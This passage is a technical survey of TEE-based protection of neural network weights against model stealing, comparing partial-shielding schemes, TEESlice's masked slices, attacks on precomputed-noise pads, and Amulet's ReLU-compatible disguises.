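| Network and dataset | Last layers | First layers | Largest weights | Random layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 81.18% | 100% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 100% | 100% | 90.58% | 100% |
| AlexNet, STL-10 | 39.44% | 100% | 100% | 84.31% |
| AlexNet, UTKFace | 39.44% | 100% | 71.82% | 60.69% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
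| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 100% | 100% | 94.71% | 100% |
| ResNet18, STL-10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet18, UTKFace | 37.46% | 38.55% | 61.48% | 100% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 100% | 100% | 87.43% | 100% |
| VGG16, STL-10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG16, UTKFace | 69.23% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 82.13% | 94.88% | 90.60% | 95.42% |

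In 35 of the 48 combinations, only shielding the whole network was enough. Most of the cases where shielding much less was enough come from UTKFace, where the attacker already gets 45–49% from labels alone and there is less to hide. Without UTKFace, the averages rise to 93% for the last layers, 95% for the largest weights, 98% for the random layers and 100% for the first layers.

Shielding the last layers takes the smallest share of the arithmetic on average, which fits the earlier argument for placing a block at the end of the network. But the share depends on the dataset. For AlexNet, it was 39.44% on STL-10 and 100% on CIFAR-10, although both datasets have ten classes of everyday objects. Zhang and colleagues found no rule that predicts the right share, so an owner would have to simulate the theft for each network and dataset.

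In VGG16, each of the last three convolutions accounts for 3.01% of the arithmetic, and earlier ones account for up to 12%. The last nine of the 13 convolutions together account for 69.23%, the share that the enclave had to hold on UTKFace, along with their activation functions. On the other three datasets, it had to hold all 13.

DarkneTZ needs far less shielding for its original purpose, which is to stop attackers from identifying training records. In VGG16, shielding the last one to four convolutional layers, depending on the dataset, was enough to reduce such attacks to guesswork. Averaged over all 12 cases, the shielded layers accounted for 16.51% of the computation.

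Some of the 100% entries probably overstate how much an owner needs to shield. VGG16's first convolution holds 1,792 of roughly 15 million weights, and a surrogate that copies only that layer should do hardly better than one that copies nothing. Random variation between training runs could have pushed a configuration that exposes only that layer outside the margin, or the tests could have changed the number of shielded layers by several at a time. Still, a true threshold of 95% instead of 100% would make little difference to the owner.

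Shielding this much saves very little time compared with shielding the whole network. Zhang and colleagues assume that arithmetic runs about 30 times slower in an enclave than on a GPU. If the enclave does 82.13% of the work, inference takes about 83% as long as it would with everything inside, before counting crossings between the enclave and the GPU. They also found in measurements on SGX that running time rose steadily with the enclave's share of the computation.

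### Why the exposed layers give so much away

Zhang and colleagues trace the weakness to owners choosing which layers to shield only after fine-tuning a public network on private data. Fine-tuning changes the weights in every layer, which spreads private information through the whole network, so any layer placed on the accelerator exposes some of it.

DarkneTZ shields only the last layer, so the attacker has little to replace. In ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, that layer turns 512 numbers into scores for 100 classes and has 51,300 weights and biases. The attacker has fewer than 500 labels, about five per class. These are enough to tell the classes apart because the exposed layers already turn images of the same class into similar vectors, though they would be far too few to learn a good image classifier from scratch. The surrogate reached 70.11%, compared with 81.63% without a shield.

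Shielding the first layers fails for a related reason. These layers usually detect edges and textures that are useful for almost any image, so the public versions are good substitutes. Against Serdab, the surrogate of the same network reached 78.01%. Magnitude relies on the observation that changing a few large weights ruins a network's accuracy, but an attacker who replaces the shielded weights with the public network's avoids most of the damage and reached 74.84%.

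Zhang and colleagues conclude that an accelerator should hold only weights not trained on private data. They apply this principle in their design, TEESlice.

### What the benchmark leaves out

The benchmark's attacker copies weights and collects labels but doesn't record the vectors that cross the boundary.

For the last-layer designs, this omission makes no difference, because the attacker has exact copies of all the earlier layers and the surrogate computes the same vectors that enter the enclave. For the first-layer and random-layer designs, the recorded vectors would help the attacker a great deal, because each query would yield thousands of numbers instead of one label. The attack is therefore too weak for these designs, but they fail even against it. A stronger attack could only raise the compute shares in the table, most of which are already 100%.

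Other limits of the benchmark could favour the attacker. In every case, the owner had fine-tuned a public network that the attacker also had. If an owner trains from scratch, the attacker has no ready-made substitute for the shielded layers, so a smaller shield might be enough. The attacker would still have exact copies of the exposed layers, though, and would need to learn only the shielded ones.

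The networks are also old and small. AlexNet dates from 2012, VGG16 from 2014 and ResNet18 from 2015, and ResNet18 has about 11 million weights. The percentages average 12 cases, all image classification, so they don't predict the share that a different network would need. The finding that private information spreads through all the layers is likely to carry over better to other networks, since it depends on how owners fine-tune networks rather than on their size.

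### Choosing layers by what they learned

Position, size and chance are crude ways to choose what to shield. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *TensorShield*, choose weights by how much private training changed what a layer does. They call each layer's array of weights a tensor and give tensor k the score

Iₖ = (1/n) Σᵢ (∂L/∂wᵢ) Δwᵢ × (1 − cos(Aₖ, A′ₖ))

The first factor measures how much the updates Δwᵢ to the tensor's n weights contributed to reducing the training loss L, averaged so that large tensors don't score higher just because of their size. The second compares attention maps from the secret network (Aₖ) and the public one (A′ₖ), which show the parts of an image that most influence each network's decision. If the maps are alike, their cosine similarity is close to 1 and the score is close to zero, because an attacker can get the same ability from the public network.

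Suppose tensor A has a first factor of 0.8 and maps with a similarity of 0.95, while tensor B has a first factor of 0.3 and maps with a similarity of 0.4. Their scores are 0.04 and 0.18, so B is shielded before A, even though A did more to reduce the loss.

The owner then simulates the theft with the top-ranked tensors shielded, and shields more until the surrogate learns as slowly as it does in the whole-model baseline. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, seven tensors were too few and nine were enough. Finally, the owner reduces the shielded portion of each tensor as far as possible without weakening the protection. The simulation needs at most 20 rounds of training instead of the usual 100, which makes it practical to repeat for each network.

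Sun and colleagues tested four image networks on four datasets against the same kind of attacker as Zhang and colleagues. On average, the surrogate's accuracy was 1.03 times the whole-model baseline. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, shielding about 8% of the weights was enough. In the same test, a DarkneTZ-style shield around the last four layers failed with over 85% of the weights inside the enclave. Like Zhang and colleagues, they found that the best number of first or last layers to shield varied with the dataset.

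The 8% is a share of weights rather than arithmetic, so it can't be compared directly with the shares in the benchmark. ResNet18's last layers hold most of its weights but do a much smaller part of its computation. Running times are a better comparison. On a mobile development board, ResNet18 took 0.124 seconds per CIFAR-100 image with TensorShield and 0.299 seconds with Occlumency, which runs the whole network in the enclave. TensorShield was therefore 2.4 times as fast, a much smaller gain than one would expect from the 8% figure.

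This shield may not stop a determined attacker. Sun and colleagues used the same model-stealing attack, Knockoff Nets, both to choose which tensors to shield and to test the result, and a tensor that matters little to that attack may matter more to a different one. The models they tried to protect were also less accurate, which leaves an attacker less to gain. Their ResNet18 had an accuracy of 60.72% on CIFAR-100, compared with 79.94% for the network that Zhang and colleagues attacked.

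The values that cross the enclave boundary are a more serious problem. TensorShield masks only the vectors that would help an attacker identify training records, and for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 it masks none. The tensors it shields are scattered through the network, so a shielded convolution can have exposed layers on both sides. An attacker who records the convolution's inputs and outputs can then solve for its weights, as with any layer shielded on its own.

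Sun and colleagues identify the first convolution in ResNet18's third group of layers as one of the tensors that hold private information. It has 128 input channels, so each 3×3 filter has 1,153 unknowns including the bias. If the enclave returns the convolution's raw output as an 8×8 map, 19 images give enough equations to solve for them. With a 2×2 map, 289 images would be enough, which is still fewer than the 500 queries that the threat model allows for CIFAR-100.

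Masking all the crossings would block this calculation but would also lose some of the speed. On larger images, TensorShield already sends the chosen tensors to the GPU in disguised form instead of running them in the enclave. ResNet18 then took 0.863 seconds on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, compared with 3.821 seconds for Occlumency. In this mode, the design's security depends on how secure the disguise is.

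### Hiding real layers among decoys

*Phantom* (Bai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2025) sends every linear layer to the GPU and adds small decoy convolutions, placed by reinforcement learning. The enclave runs the activation functions and holds the keys that identify the real results. To reduce the number of crossings between the enclave and the GPU, the owner adds decoys only to the layers where they do the most damage to an attacker's copy. The fastest version in the *Phantom* poster protects three layers.

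The attacker could use up to 10% of the training data, ten times as much as in the benchmark. Bai and colleagues report that unauthorized accuracy still fell to around 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100, the same as guessing. Latency was 35% lower than for TEESlice.

An attacker's accuracy at the level of guessing is a misleading sign of security. In the benchmark, an attacker who ignored the accelerator and started from a public ResNet18 reached 19.88% on CIFAR-10 and 15.41% on CIFAR-100 with a tenth of the data. Phantom's low figures mean that the decoys make the GPU's copy a bad starting point, so a sensible attacker would start from something else. A better test is whether anything on the GPU lets the attacker beat the whole-model baseline.

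Phantom leaves the real weights of its undisturbed layers on the GPU, and the attacker can look for the real results in the layers with decoys. If the enclave returns its output unmasked, the next layer's input equals the activation function applied to the real result, so the attacker can apply the function to each candidate result and see which one matches. The decoys therefore stay secret only if the enclave masks the data it exchanges with the GPU, and Phantom's security depends on how the enclave does this as well as on the number of layers with decoys.

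Zheng, Li and Ding (2026), in *MirageNet*, also use decoys but reject the idea that a small set of layers is enough. They argue that an attacker can find a small protected portion because altered weights stand out from the smooth distribution of trained ones, and then retrain only that portion. Their method, ConvShatter, therefore disguises every convolution filter, or kernel. It splits each kernel Wᵢ into

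Wᵢ = Bᵢ + Σⱼ cⱼPⱼ

where Bᵢ is a damaged kernel and the Pⱼ are kernels that the whole layer shares. The GPU receives the damaged kernels, the shared ones and some decoys in shuffled order. The enclave keeps the coefficients cⱼ and the order, and combines the results.

In the efficient version of ConvShatter, all the kernels in a layer use the same coefficients, so the enclave adds the same correction to each. The damaged kernels therefore differ from one another exactly as the real ones do. The correction is a rank-1 mask, a type of mask that attackers have already removed from other designs. ConvShatter also shuffles each kernel's input channels, and most of its protection probably comes from that step.

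Zheng and colleagues report that model stealing falls to the level of guessing. They also claim 16% lower overhead than comparable schemes, but this figure is provisional because their abstract still contains a note to replace it with the real value.

### Language models and a missing experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the five groupings only on image networks, and used the language model BART only to test TEESlice. Wang and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues experimented on larger language models, but they tested disguised weights, not the choice of which layers to keep inside the enclave. Sun and colleagues leave language models to future work, citing a survey of popular Android apps in which 87.7% of the models were convolutional networks.

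*SecureInfer* (Nayan, Zhang and Sun, 2025) proposes shielding a language model's nonlinear layers, attention-head projections, feed-forward transformations and any LoRA adapters, which are small trained matrices that owners add to a fixed network. Attention projections and feed-forward layers contain most of a transformer's weights, so this design does not support the idea that shielding a small set of layers is enough.

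None of these studies varies only the number of linear layers the enclave shields with each activation function. Such a test would use one network and one attacker who records everything that crosses the enclave boundary. The enclave would first hold one linear layer with its activation function, then two linear layers with the activation function between them, and so on. The closest existing result is the last-layer series for VGG16, where the shield grows by whole convolutions. But that block always sits at the end of the network and returns only a label, so the series doesn't show how well a block of the same length would resist attack in the middle, where its full output crosses the boundary.

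## Private layers beside a public network, with masked traffic

An owner can keep weights trained on private data off the accelerator by deciding what to shield before fine-tuning rather than after. The owner freezes a public network, trains only a few new layers on the private data, and keeps those layers in the enclave. The accelerator then holds only public weights.

### Freezing the public part

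*eNNclave* (Schlögl and Böhme, 2020) uses the simplest form of this idea, splitting a VGG16 image classifier in two. The convolutions keep their public weights and run outside the enclave. The fully connected layers at the end, which the owner trains on private data, run inside an SGX enclave that returns only a label. Data crosses the boundary once in each direction. The vector entering the enclave needs no mask, because an attacker could compute it from the public weights.

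To measure the loss in accuracy, they trained each network twice, once with every layer trainable and once with the public layers frozen.

| Private task | Data behind the public network | All layers trained | Only the last layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing 67 kinds of indoor scene | ImageNet, general photographs | 59.7% | 57.1% |
| Recognizing 67 kinds of indoor scene | Photographs of places | 62.9% | 60.1% |
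| Predicting star ratings of music reviews | Book reviews | 48.5% | 47.0% |

Freezing the public layers lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues found a much larger loss, 34% on average, when they applied eNNclave to their own networks and datasets. But they kept only the last layer in the enclave, while Schlögl and Böhme kept the whole fully connected part, which has about five million weights in the scene classifier. A single layer on top of frozen ones can learn much less. Schlögl and Böhme also had only 5,360 training images of indoor scenes, which may be too few for training every layer to help much.

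### Training and pruning the slices

Zhang and colleagues' design, TEESlice, puts private layers throughout the network instead of only at the end. They call the frozen public network the backbone and the small private layers slices. A slice takes the output of one backbone layer and adds its result to the input of another, at most two layers later. Each slice is 18 times smaller than the backbone layer it feeds. TEESlice builds on NetTailor, an earlier method for adapting a public network to a new task. NetTailor was not designed for security and produced too many slices for an enclave.

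The owner begins with a slice for every permitted pair of backbone layers. Each slice has an importance number α that multiplies its output. Training adjusts these numbers and the slices' weights but leaves the backbone's weights unchanged. It penalizes complexity as well as errors, so α shrinks for slices that contribute little.

To shrink the network, the owner then deletes every slice whose α is below 0.05 and continues pruning in rounds. In each round, they check whether the network reaches 99% of the accuracy of an ordinary fine-tuned network, which would be 79.2% if the ordinary network scores 80%. If it does, they save a copy, delete the slices with the smallest α and continue training. If it doesn't, they train for another round without deleting anything. After a fixed number of rounds, the owner uses the last saved copy.

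Zhang and colleagues trained each of the two stages for half as long as the ordinary network, so the total training time was the same. An owner who prunes too little slows the network but exposes nothing, because every slice stays in the enclave. The owner therefore doesn't need to simulate a theft first, which the earlier designs required.

### Why the traffic needs a mask

During inference, the accelerator computes the backbone's linear layers, and the enclave computes the slices and all the activation functions. Data therefore passes between them at every linear layer of the backbone, and it would expose the slices if it were not masked.

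Suppose a slice A runs beside a backbone layer with weights W, and the input to the next layer is

h₂ = φ(Wh₁) + αA(h₁)

W and φ are public, so an attacker who sees h₁ and h₂ unmasked can subtract φ(Wh₁) from h₂ to get αA(h₁), the slice's contribution. The slice is then a shielded layer with a visible input and output, and its small size makes it easier to solve for.

Backbone layers before the first slice don't have this problem. The attacker can compute their values from the network's input and the public weights, so masking them would protect nothing.

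### The one-time pad

TEESlice uses the same kind of mask as Slalom, but to protect the slices instead of a user's input. Take one backbone layer whose job is to compute Wh. The enclave rounds the entries of h to 8-bit integers. It also fixes a large prime p and draws a fresh random number between 0 and p − 1 for each entry. These random numbers form the pad r, and the accelerator receives

e = (h + r) mod p

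where "mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p. The accelerator returns We mod p. Multiplying by W treats the two parts of the sum separately, so

We = Wh + Wr (mod p)

and the enclave gets Wh by subtracting Wr, which it has prepared beforehand. If the layer has a bias, the enclave can add it afterwards.

Here is the calculation for a single input of 5, a weight of 3, a pad of 99 and the prime 101.

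| Step | Where | Calculation | Result mod 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare the correction | Enclave, before the query | 3 × 99 = 297 | 95 |
| Mask the input | Enclave | 5 + 99 = 104 | 3 |
| Multiply | Accelerator | 3 × 3 = 9 | 9 |
| Remove the pad | Enclave | 9 − 95 = −86 | 15 |

The result is 3 × 5, as it should be. The attacker has seen the 3, but an input of 40 with a pad of 64 would also have produced it. Every input from 0 to 100 has exactly one pad that gives 3, and all pads are equally likely, so the 3 carries no information about the input. The attacker learns nothing more from the 9, because the accelerator calculated it from the 3 and a public weight.

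The prime has to be larger than the range of the true outputs. With a weight of 30 instead of 3, the true output would be 150, and the enclave would get 49 after reduction modulo 101. Zhang and colleagues require only that p exceed 2⁸, which is enough to preserve an 8-bit input but not enough to preserve the output of a layer.

Each output of a 3×3 convolution with 512 input channels is a sum of 4,608 products. If inputs and weights lie between −128 and 127, the sum can reach about 75 million, positive or negative, so a prime above 151 million is always large enough to represent it. A smaller prime is enough if the actual outputs stay well below this worst case. With the larger prime, masked inputs can be nearly as large as the prime, so the accelerator must compute exactly with inputs of about 28 bits, even though the original inputs had only 8.

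When the enclave uses each pad once, the accelerator holds only public weights and random numbers, both of which an attacker could produce without the device. An attacker who only observes the accelerator therefore learns nothing beyond what the labels reveal. The disguises in earlier designs have no security argument this strong.

### A new correction for every layer and query

As in Slalom, the enclave needs Wr ready before the query arrives, because computing it during the query would take as much work as computing Wh.

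A pad is safe to use only once. If the enclave masks the inputs 5 and 12 by adding the same pad of 99 modulo 101, the accelerator receives 3 and 10, which differ by 7, the same difference as between the inputs. An attacker who knows one input can then compute the other. The enclave therefore needs a separate stored correction for every masked layer and every query.

Li and colleagues, in their longer paper on TEESlice, describe two ways to supply the corrections. The enclave can compute them while the device is idle, or the model owner can compute them on a server and send them. If the enclave computes them, it still does all of the masked layers' linear arithmetic, only earlier. This speeds up a phone that answers a few questions a day, but not a device that runs the network continuously. If the owner's server computes them, it does about as much arithmetic per query as it would to run those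 layers itself. This may still be worthwhile because the user's data stays on the device.

### Checking the accelerator's answers

The pad hides data but doesn't prevent tampering. If the accelerator adds 1 to the number it returns, the unmasked number also rises by 1. An active attacker could therefore shift hidden vectors by chosen amounts and watch for changes in the label, which gives them more control than changing the input image.

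TEESlice guards against this with an algorithm that Freivalds published in 1977 for checking a matrix product without repeating it. For each layer, the enclave picks a secret random vector s with one entry per output and computes t = Wᵀs in advance. When the accelerator returns z for the masked input e, the enclave checks whether

s · z = t · e (mod p)

A correct answer always passes, because s · (We) = (Wᵀs) · e. If the accelerator instead returns We + d, where d is a nonzero error vector, the check passes only if s · d = 0. At any position where d is nonzero, only one of the p possible values for that entry of s makes the total zero, whatever the other entries of s are. The attacker doesn't know s, so a wrong answer passes with probability 1/p, which is about 1% for the prime 101 and one in two billion for the prime 2³¹ − 1.

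For example, let W = [[2, 1], [1, 3]] and s = (7, 20), with the prime 101. Then t = (34, 67). For the masked input (3, 10), the correct answer is (16, 33), and both sides of the check equal 772, or 65 mod 101. If the accelerator returns (17, 33), the left side becomes 72 and the enclave rejects the answer.

For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, the product takes 589,824 multiplications and the check takes 1,536. The enclave can reuse t for every query because neither s nor t ever leaves it. There is little reason to skip the check for any answer, since it adds so little computation and an active attacker could exploit each unchecked answer. Zhang and colleagues, however, suggest running it periodically.

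### Measured theft, compute share and accuracy

Zhang and colleagues tested TEESlice with the same attack, networks and datasets as the five older groupings. They always used ResNet18 as the backbone, even when the owner's original network was an AlexNet or a VGG16. The surrogate's accuracy averaged 1.23 times the whole-model baseline, compared with 3.76 times for SOTER, the best of the older designs. Attempts to identify training records succeeded 50% of the time, the same as random guessing.

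They also varied what the attacker knows about the network. The table gives plain averages over the 12 cases.

| Attacker's situation | Average surrogate accuracy |
|---|---|
| No shield | 84.2% |
| TEESlice, attacker knows the backbone and the slices' positions | 29.1% |
| TEESlice, attacker knows only the backbone | 31.2% |
| TEESlice, attacker knows the architecture of the owner's original network | 26.6% |
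| Whole-model baseline | 24.3% |

The surrogates did slightly better against TEESlice than against the whole-model baseline, even though the masked traffic should reveal nothing. The size of the network the attacker trains explains part of this. Li and colleagues also tested ResNet34, which is larger than the backbone, as a surrogate, and attackers did better with it than with the backbone on every dataset.

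Network size can't be the whole explanation. When the original network was a ResNet18, an attacker who knew only the backbone apparently started from the same public ResNet18 as in the whole-model baseline, yet averaged 31.9%, compared with 25.6% there. The gap may be due to chance, or a network built around a frozen public backbone may behave more like the public one, which would make its labels easier to imitate. If the second explanation is right, the design slightly weakens security in a way that no mask can fix.

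Zhang and colleagues also gave the attacker between 50 and 30,000 queries on CIFAR-100, where the usual cap is 500. TEESlice did not differ significantly from the whole-model baseline (p = 0.81). A large leak would probably have shown up, but this doesn't prove that the two are equally secure.

On average, the enclave did 4.95% of the arithmetic, compared with 82% to 95% for the older schemes at the same level of security. The share ranged from 0.34% for VGG16 on CIFAR-10 to 12.48% for AlexNet on two datasets. All the sliced networks have the same backbone, so the share probably varies because Zhang and colleagues measured it against the original network's arithmetic, which is small for AlexNet and large for VGG16. Li and colleagues' 20 cases, which include two deeper networks, had an average share of 3.44% and a stealing ratio of 1.32.

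These shares cover linear layers, convolutions and batch normalization, but not ReLU, masking or preparing corrections, so they describe the slices better than they describe the enclave's total workload.

The next table compares the accuracy of the original fine-tuned networks with that of the TEESlice versions.

| Original network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
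| AlexNet, original | 83.71% | 56.46% | 76.54% | 89.42% |
| AlexNet, TEESlice | 86.37% | 61.96% | 80.17% | 88.92% |
| ResNet18, original | 95.47% | 79.94% | 87.51% | 86.97% |
| ResNet18, TEESlice | 93.65% | 76.79% | 86.22% | 88.24% |
| VGG16, original | 91.62% | 73.03% | 89.67% | 89.19% |
| VGG16, TEESlice | 93.06% | 73.11% | 89.42% | 89.46% |

Zhang and colleagues report an average loss of 0.34% of the original accuracy. They left out AlexNet, which mostly gained accuracy because the ResNet18 backbone is a better network. The eight remaining pairs in the table give a loss of about 0.5%, which is still small.

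Some individual losses are larger. ResNet18 lost more than three points on CIFAR-100, and in Li and colleagues' tests ResNet34 fell from 81.00% to 76.53% on the same dataset. Both losses exceed the 1% that the pruning rule is supposed to allow. CIFAR-100 has the most classes of the four datasets, and a frozen backbone may reduce accuracy more when a network has to make finer distinctions.

### Pads built from a small stock

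Preparing a fresh correction for every query takes so much computation that designers look for shortcuts. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, published in February 2026, finds that the most tempting shortcut destroys the protection.

The researchers first measured how much fresh pads slow down the language model LLaMA-3 8B when the enclave computes each correction during the query. They masked the input to one large matrix in each of the model's 32 layers. That matrix takes up 224 MB in the number format masking needs, and computing the correction took over 70 milliseconds per layer, or more than two seconds per generated token. With a 128-token prompt, the user waited 187 seconds for the first token.

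In the shortcut, the enclave stores a small, fixed set of K random vectors n₁, …, n_K, each with its correction. For every query, it draws fresh random coefficients and builds a new pad and its correction from the stored ones:

r = α₁n₁ + … + α_K n_K

With K = 10, this cut the enclave's storage to about 0.7 MB per layer and the time to 0.23 milliseconds. The first token arrived after 3.61 seconds.

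Each pad is a new mixture of the same ten vectors, so the pads hide only ten directions. Suppose the enclave stores a single vector, (1, 4, 6), and uses multiples of it to hide the values (5, 7, 1) modulo the prime 101. A coefficient of 50 gives the masked values (55, 5, 99), and a coefficient of 20 gives (25, 87, 20). In both cases, the second value minus four times the first is 88 mod 101. The true values give the same result, since 7 − 4 × 5 = −13, which is 88 mod 101. The attacker therefore learns how two hidden values are related, whatever coefficient the enclave picks.

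A masked vector in LLaMA-3 8B has 14,336 entries. Ten stored vectors leave 14,326 independent combinations of the hidden values unmasked. The attacker doesn't know the stored vectors at first, but can work out which directions they mask after observing slightly more than ten pads.

The researchers tested this on a simulation of TransLinkGuard, which hides a model by secretly reordering its weights. They assumed its designers would need the shortcut to reach this scale. The attacker, who could send chosen vectors to the enclave's masking step, used the uncovered combinations to find the secret order. The times in the table are for one layer, with ten stored vectors and a single-threaded program.

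| Model | Entries in each masked vector | Vectors the attacker sends | Time to recover one layer's secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 14,336 | 14,346 | 6.2 minutes |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 21,514 | 14.3 minutes |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 28,672 | 28,682 | 25.4 minutes |
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 53,248 | 53,258 | 100.7 minutes |

At this rate, recovering all 32 layers of LLaMA-3 8B would take a little over three hours. The recovered copy scored 82.34% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same as the original.

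Storing more vectors only made the attack take proportionally longer, and an enclave with 128 MB of memory can hold at most 56 per layer of this model. Mixing a random subset of the stored vectors for each query didn't help either, because every subset comes from the same set. Checking the accelerator's results could stop the attacker from choosing the vectors, but the pads would still span only ten dimensions.

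The shortcut also breaks SOTER's alternative to Freivalds' check. SOTER hides test vectors, whose correct results the enclave already knows, among the real vectors it sends to the accelerator. It builds these test vectors from ten stored ones, so an attacker can recognize them, return correct results for them and tamper with everything else. Freivalds' check has no test vectors because the enclave applies its secret to the real results.

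The researchers didn't attack TEESlice, whose backbone has no secret order to find. Drawing pads from a small stock would still expose nearly every combination of the values that cross the boundary, and an attacker could use those combinations to set up equations for the slices. An owner who wants TEESlice's protection therefore has to prepare single-use corrections in advance. For a model like LLaMA-3 8B, an enclave of the kind tested would need more than half an hour to prepare the corrections for a 1,000-token answer, counting only one matrix per layer.

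### Finding a suitable backbone

TEESlice depends on a public network that already suits the owner's task. Zhang and colleagues tested it on images of everyday objects and faces, for which good public networks exist. Schlögl and Böhme's scene classifier scored three points higher with a backbone trained on photographs of places than with one trained on general photographs. An owner with unusual data, such as industrial sensor readings, may need larger slices or have to accept lower accuracy.

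An owner who has already trained a private network can't convert it, because all its weights contain private information. The owner has to train slices beside a public network instead, and loses whatever the private network learned that the slices can't reproduce. The method is also unusable for a company whose most valuable asset is the large network itself, because freezing that network and sending it to the accelerator would expose it.

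The pad works on integers, so the owner has to choose a scale for each layer's 8-bit rounding that keeps the rounding errors small and the outputs within the range of the prime. This is harder for networks with a few very large intermediate values.

### Slices for language models

Zhang and colleagues also tested TEESlice on BART, a language model, with three standard tests of text understanding. The table gives the surrogate's accuracy.

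| Test | No shield | TEESlice | Whole-model baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, whether a film review is positive | 92.55% | 50.92% | 50.92% |
| MRPC, whether two sentences mean the same | 85.05% | 68.64% | 68.87% |
| RTE, whether one sentence follows from another | 66.79% | 46.93% | 48.38% |

TEESlice matched the whole-model baseline while the enclave did less than a tenth of the arithmetic. But SST-2 and RTE have only two possible answers, and the surrogates did no better than chance in both settings. Because the attack learned almost nothing from the labels, these results are a weak test of whether anything else leaks.

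Larger language models suit the method in one respect, because owners often adapt them with LoRA, whose small trained matrices sit beside the fixed linear layers and can serve as slices. Zhang and colleagues note that these matrices can be up to 10,000 times smaller than the model. Li and colleagues worked out this version in their longer paper. They found the importance numbers α hard to train in such large models, so they rank slices by the sum of the absolute values of their weights and prune those with the smallest sums.

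Attention is harder to outsource, because it multiplies two sets of intermediate values, the queries Q and the keys K. If the enclave masks both with pads R₁ and R₂, the accelerator computes

(Q + R₁)(K + R₂) = QK + QR₂ + R₁K + R₁R₂

The enclave can prepare R₁R₂ in advance, but QR₂ and R₁K depend on the user's text. Computing each takes as much work as computing QK, so the enclave would have to do twice the work it had sent out just to remove the pads.

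Li and colleagues therefore replace some attention layers with a simpler kind, linear attention, which multiplies intermediate values only by fixed weights and so works with the pad. Linear attention is less accurate, and using it everywhere would harm the model considerably. During training, each layer blends the two kinds:

output = β × ordinary attention + (1 − β) × linear attention

Training penalizes large values of β. Afterwards, the owner switches the layers with a small β to linear attention and leaves the others unchanged. The remaining ordinary attention layers still can't use the pad, so the enclave has to compute their products itself.

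Li and colleagues report that their version protects large language models as well as running the whole model in the enclave would. That may depend on which data the owner uses to train the replacement layers, because their new weight matrices are sent to the accelerator. The pad hides the inputs to these matrices but not the matrices themselves. If the owner trains them on private data, private information ends up on the accelerator, which TEESlice was designed to prevent. Li and colleagues' description of the method doesn't specify which data to use.

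## Running whole blocks on the accelerator, disguised or in trusted hardware

The activation-only split and TEESlice send data across the enclave boundary at every linear layer, because the enclave has to compute the activation functions in between. An owner can avoid these crossings by running linear layers and activation functions together on the accelerator. The values passed between them must stay hidden from an attacker, so either the disguise has to last through the activation functions or the accelerator has to be trusted.

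### Disguises that survive ReLU

Suppose the accelerator holds Mx instead of the vector x, where M is a secret invertible matrix. If it applies ReLU to Mx, the disguise carries over to the result only if

ReLU(Mx) = M ReLU(x)

for every x. This works when M reorders the entries of x, multiplies them by positive numbers, or does both, the same changes that turn a ReLU network's weights into functionally equivalent ones.

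No other invertible matrix works. If M has a negative entry in column j, the vector x with −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere is a counterexample, because M·ReLU(x) is all zeros but ReLU(Mx) has a positive entry. If a row of M has two positive entries, Mx can combine a negative entry of x with a positive one, which gives a smaller sum than if ReLU had first set the negative entry to zero. Each row of M must therefore have exactly one nonzero entry, which must be positive.

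The table follows x = (3, −2) through a matrix that reorders and scales, and through one that mixes the two entries.

| Step | M = [[0, 2], [5, 0]] | M = [[1, 1], [1, 2]] |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised vector Mx | (−4, 15) | (1, −1) |
| After ReLU | (0, 15) | (1, 0) |
| After multiplying by M⁻¹ | (3, 0) | (2, −1) |
| True ReLU(x) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |

A better decoding method wouldn't make the second matrix work. The matrix turns x = (7, −6) into (1, −5). ReLU then zeroes the −5, the only number that distinguished this input from the earlier one, and again gives (1, 0), although ReLU(x) is now (7, 0).

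GELU works only with disguises that reorder its inputs. Scaling them fails because GELU(1) is about 0.84 and GELU(2) about 1.95, so doubling the input doesn't double the output. *ObfuscaTune* (2024) disguises a language model's linear layers with random matrices but keeps the nonlinear layers in the enclave, because the enclave couldn't undo the disguise once a nonlinear layer had been applied.

If the accelerator can apply ReLU to disguised values without help, it holds a working copy of the block, and only the order and scale of the values in the block's input and output are secret. To protect the weights, a design has to use a stronger disguise for the linear layers and change it before each activation function.

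### How Amulet changes the disguise

*Amulet*, published in December 2025, does this on the accelerator. As with the disguised weights earlier, each row of the matrix X holds one token or image. For a linear layer with weights W, the accelerator receives

X̃ = PXQ₀ and W̃ = Q₀⁻¹WQ₁

and computes X̃W̃ = P(XW)Q₁. Q₀ and Q₁ are random matrices that mix all the columns, and Q₁ then disguises the next layer's input. P mixes the rows, so it is a single number when the network processes one image at a time. For convolutions, the Q matrices mix channels. The enclave merges batch normalization into the convolution before it, and average pooling works on the disguised values without any change.

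Before each ReLU, the accelerator uses two matrices from the enclave, M₁ and M₂, to swap this mixture for a shuffle:

M₁(X̃ ⊗ R₂)M₂ = Π₃(Π₁XΠ₂ ⊗ R)Π₄

The symbol ⊗ stands for the Kronecker product, which replaces each entry of the first matrix with a copy of the second matrix multiplied by that entry. The Π matrices are random reorderings, and R is a product of three random matrices with positive entries, one of which is R₂. M₁ and M₂ remove P and Q and add the shuffle in one step, so the accelerator never holds X undisguised.

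For example, let x = (2, −1) and R = (0.5, 3). Their Kronecker product is (1, 6, −0.5, −3), which the shuffle might turn into (−3, 1, −0.5, 6). ReLU then gives (0, 1, 0, 6). In the original order, this is (1, 6, 0, 0), which equals (2, 0) ⊗ (0.5, 3), and (2, 0) is ReLU(x). The accelerator then uses the inverses of M₁ and M₂ to convert the result to the form PReLU(X)Q for the next linear layer.

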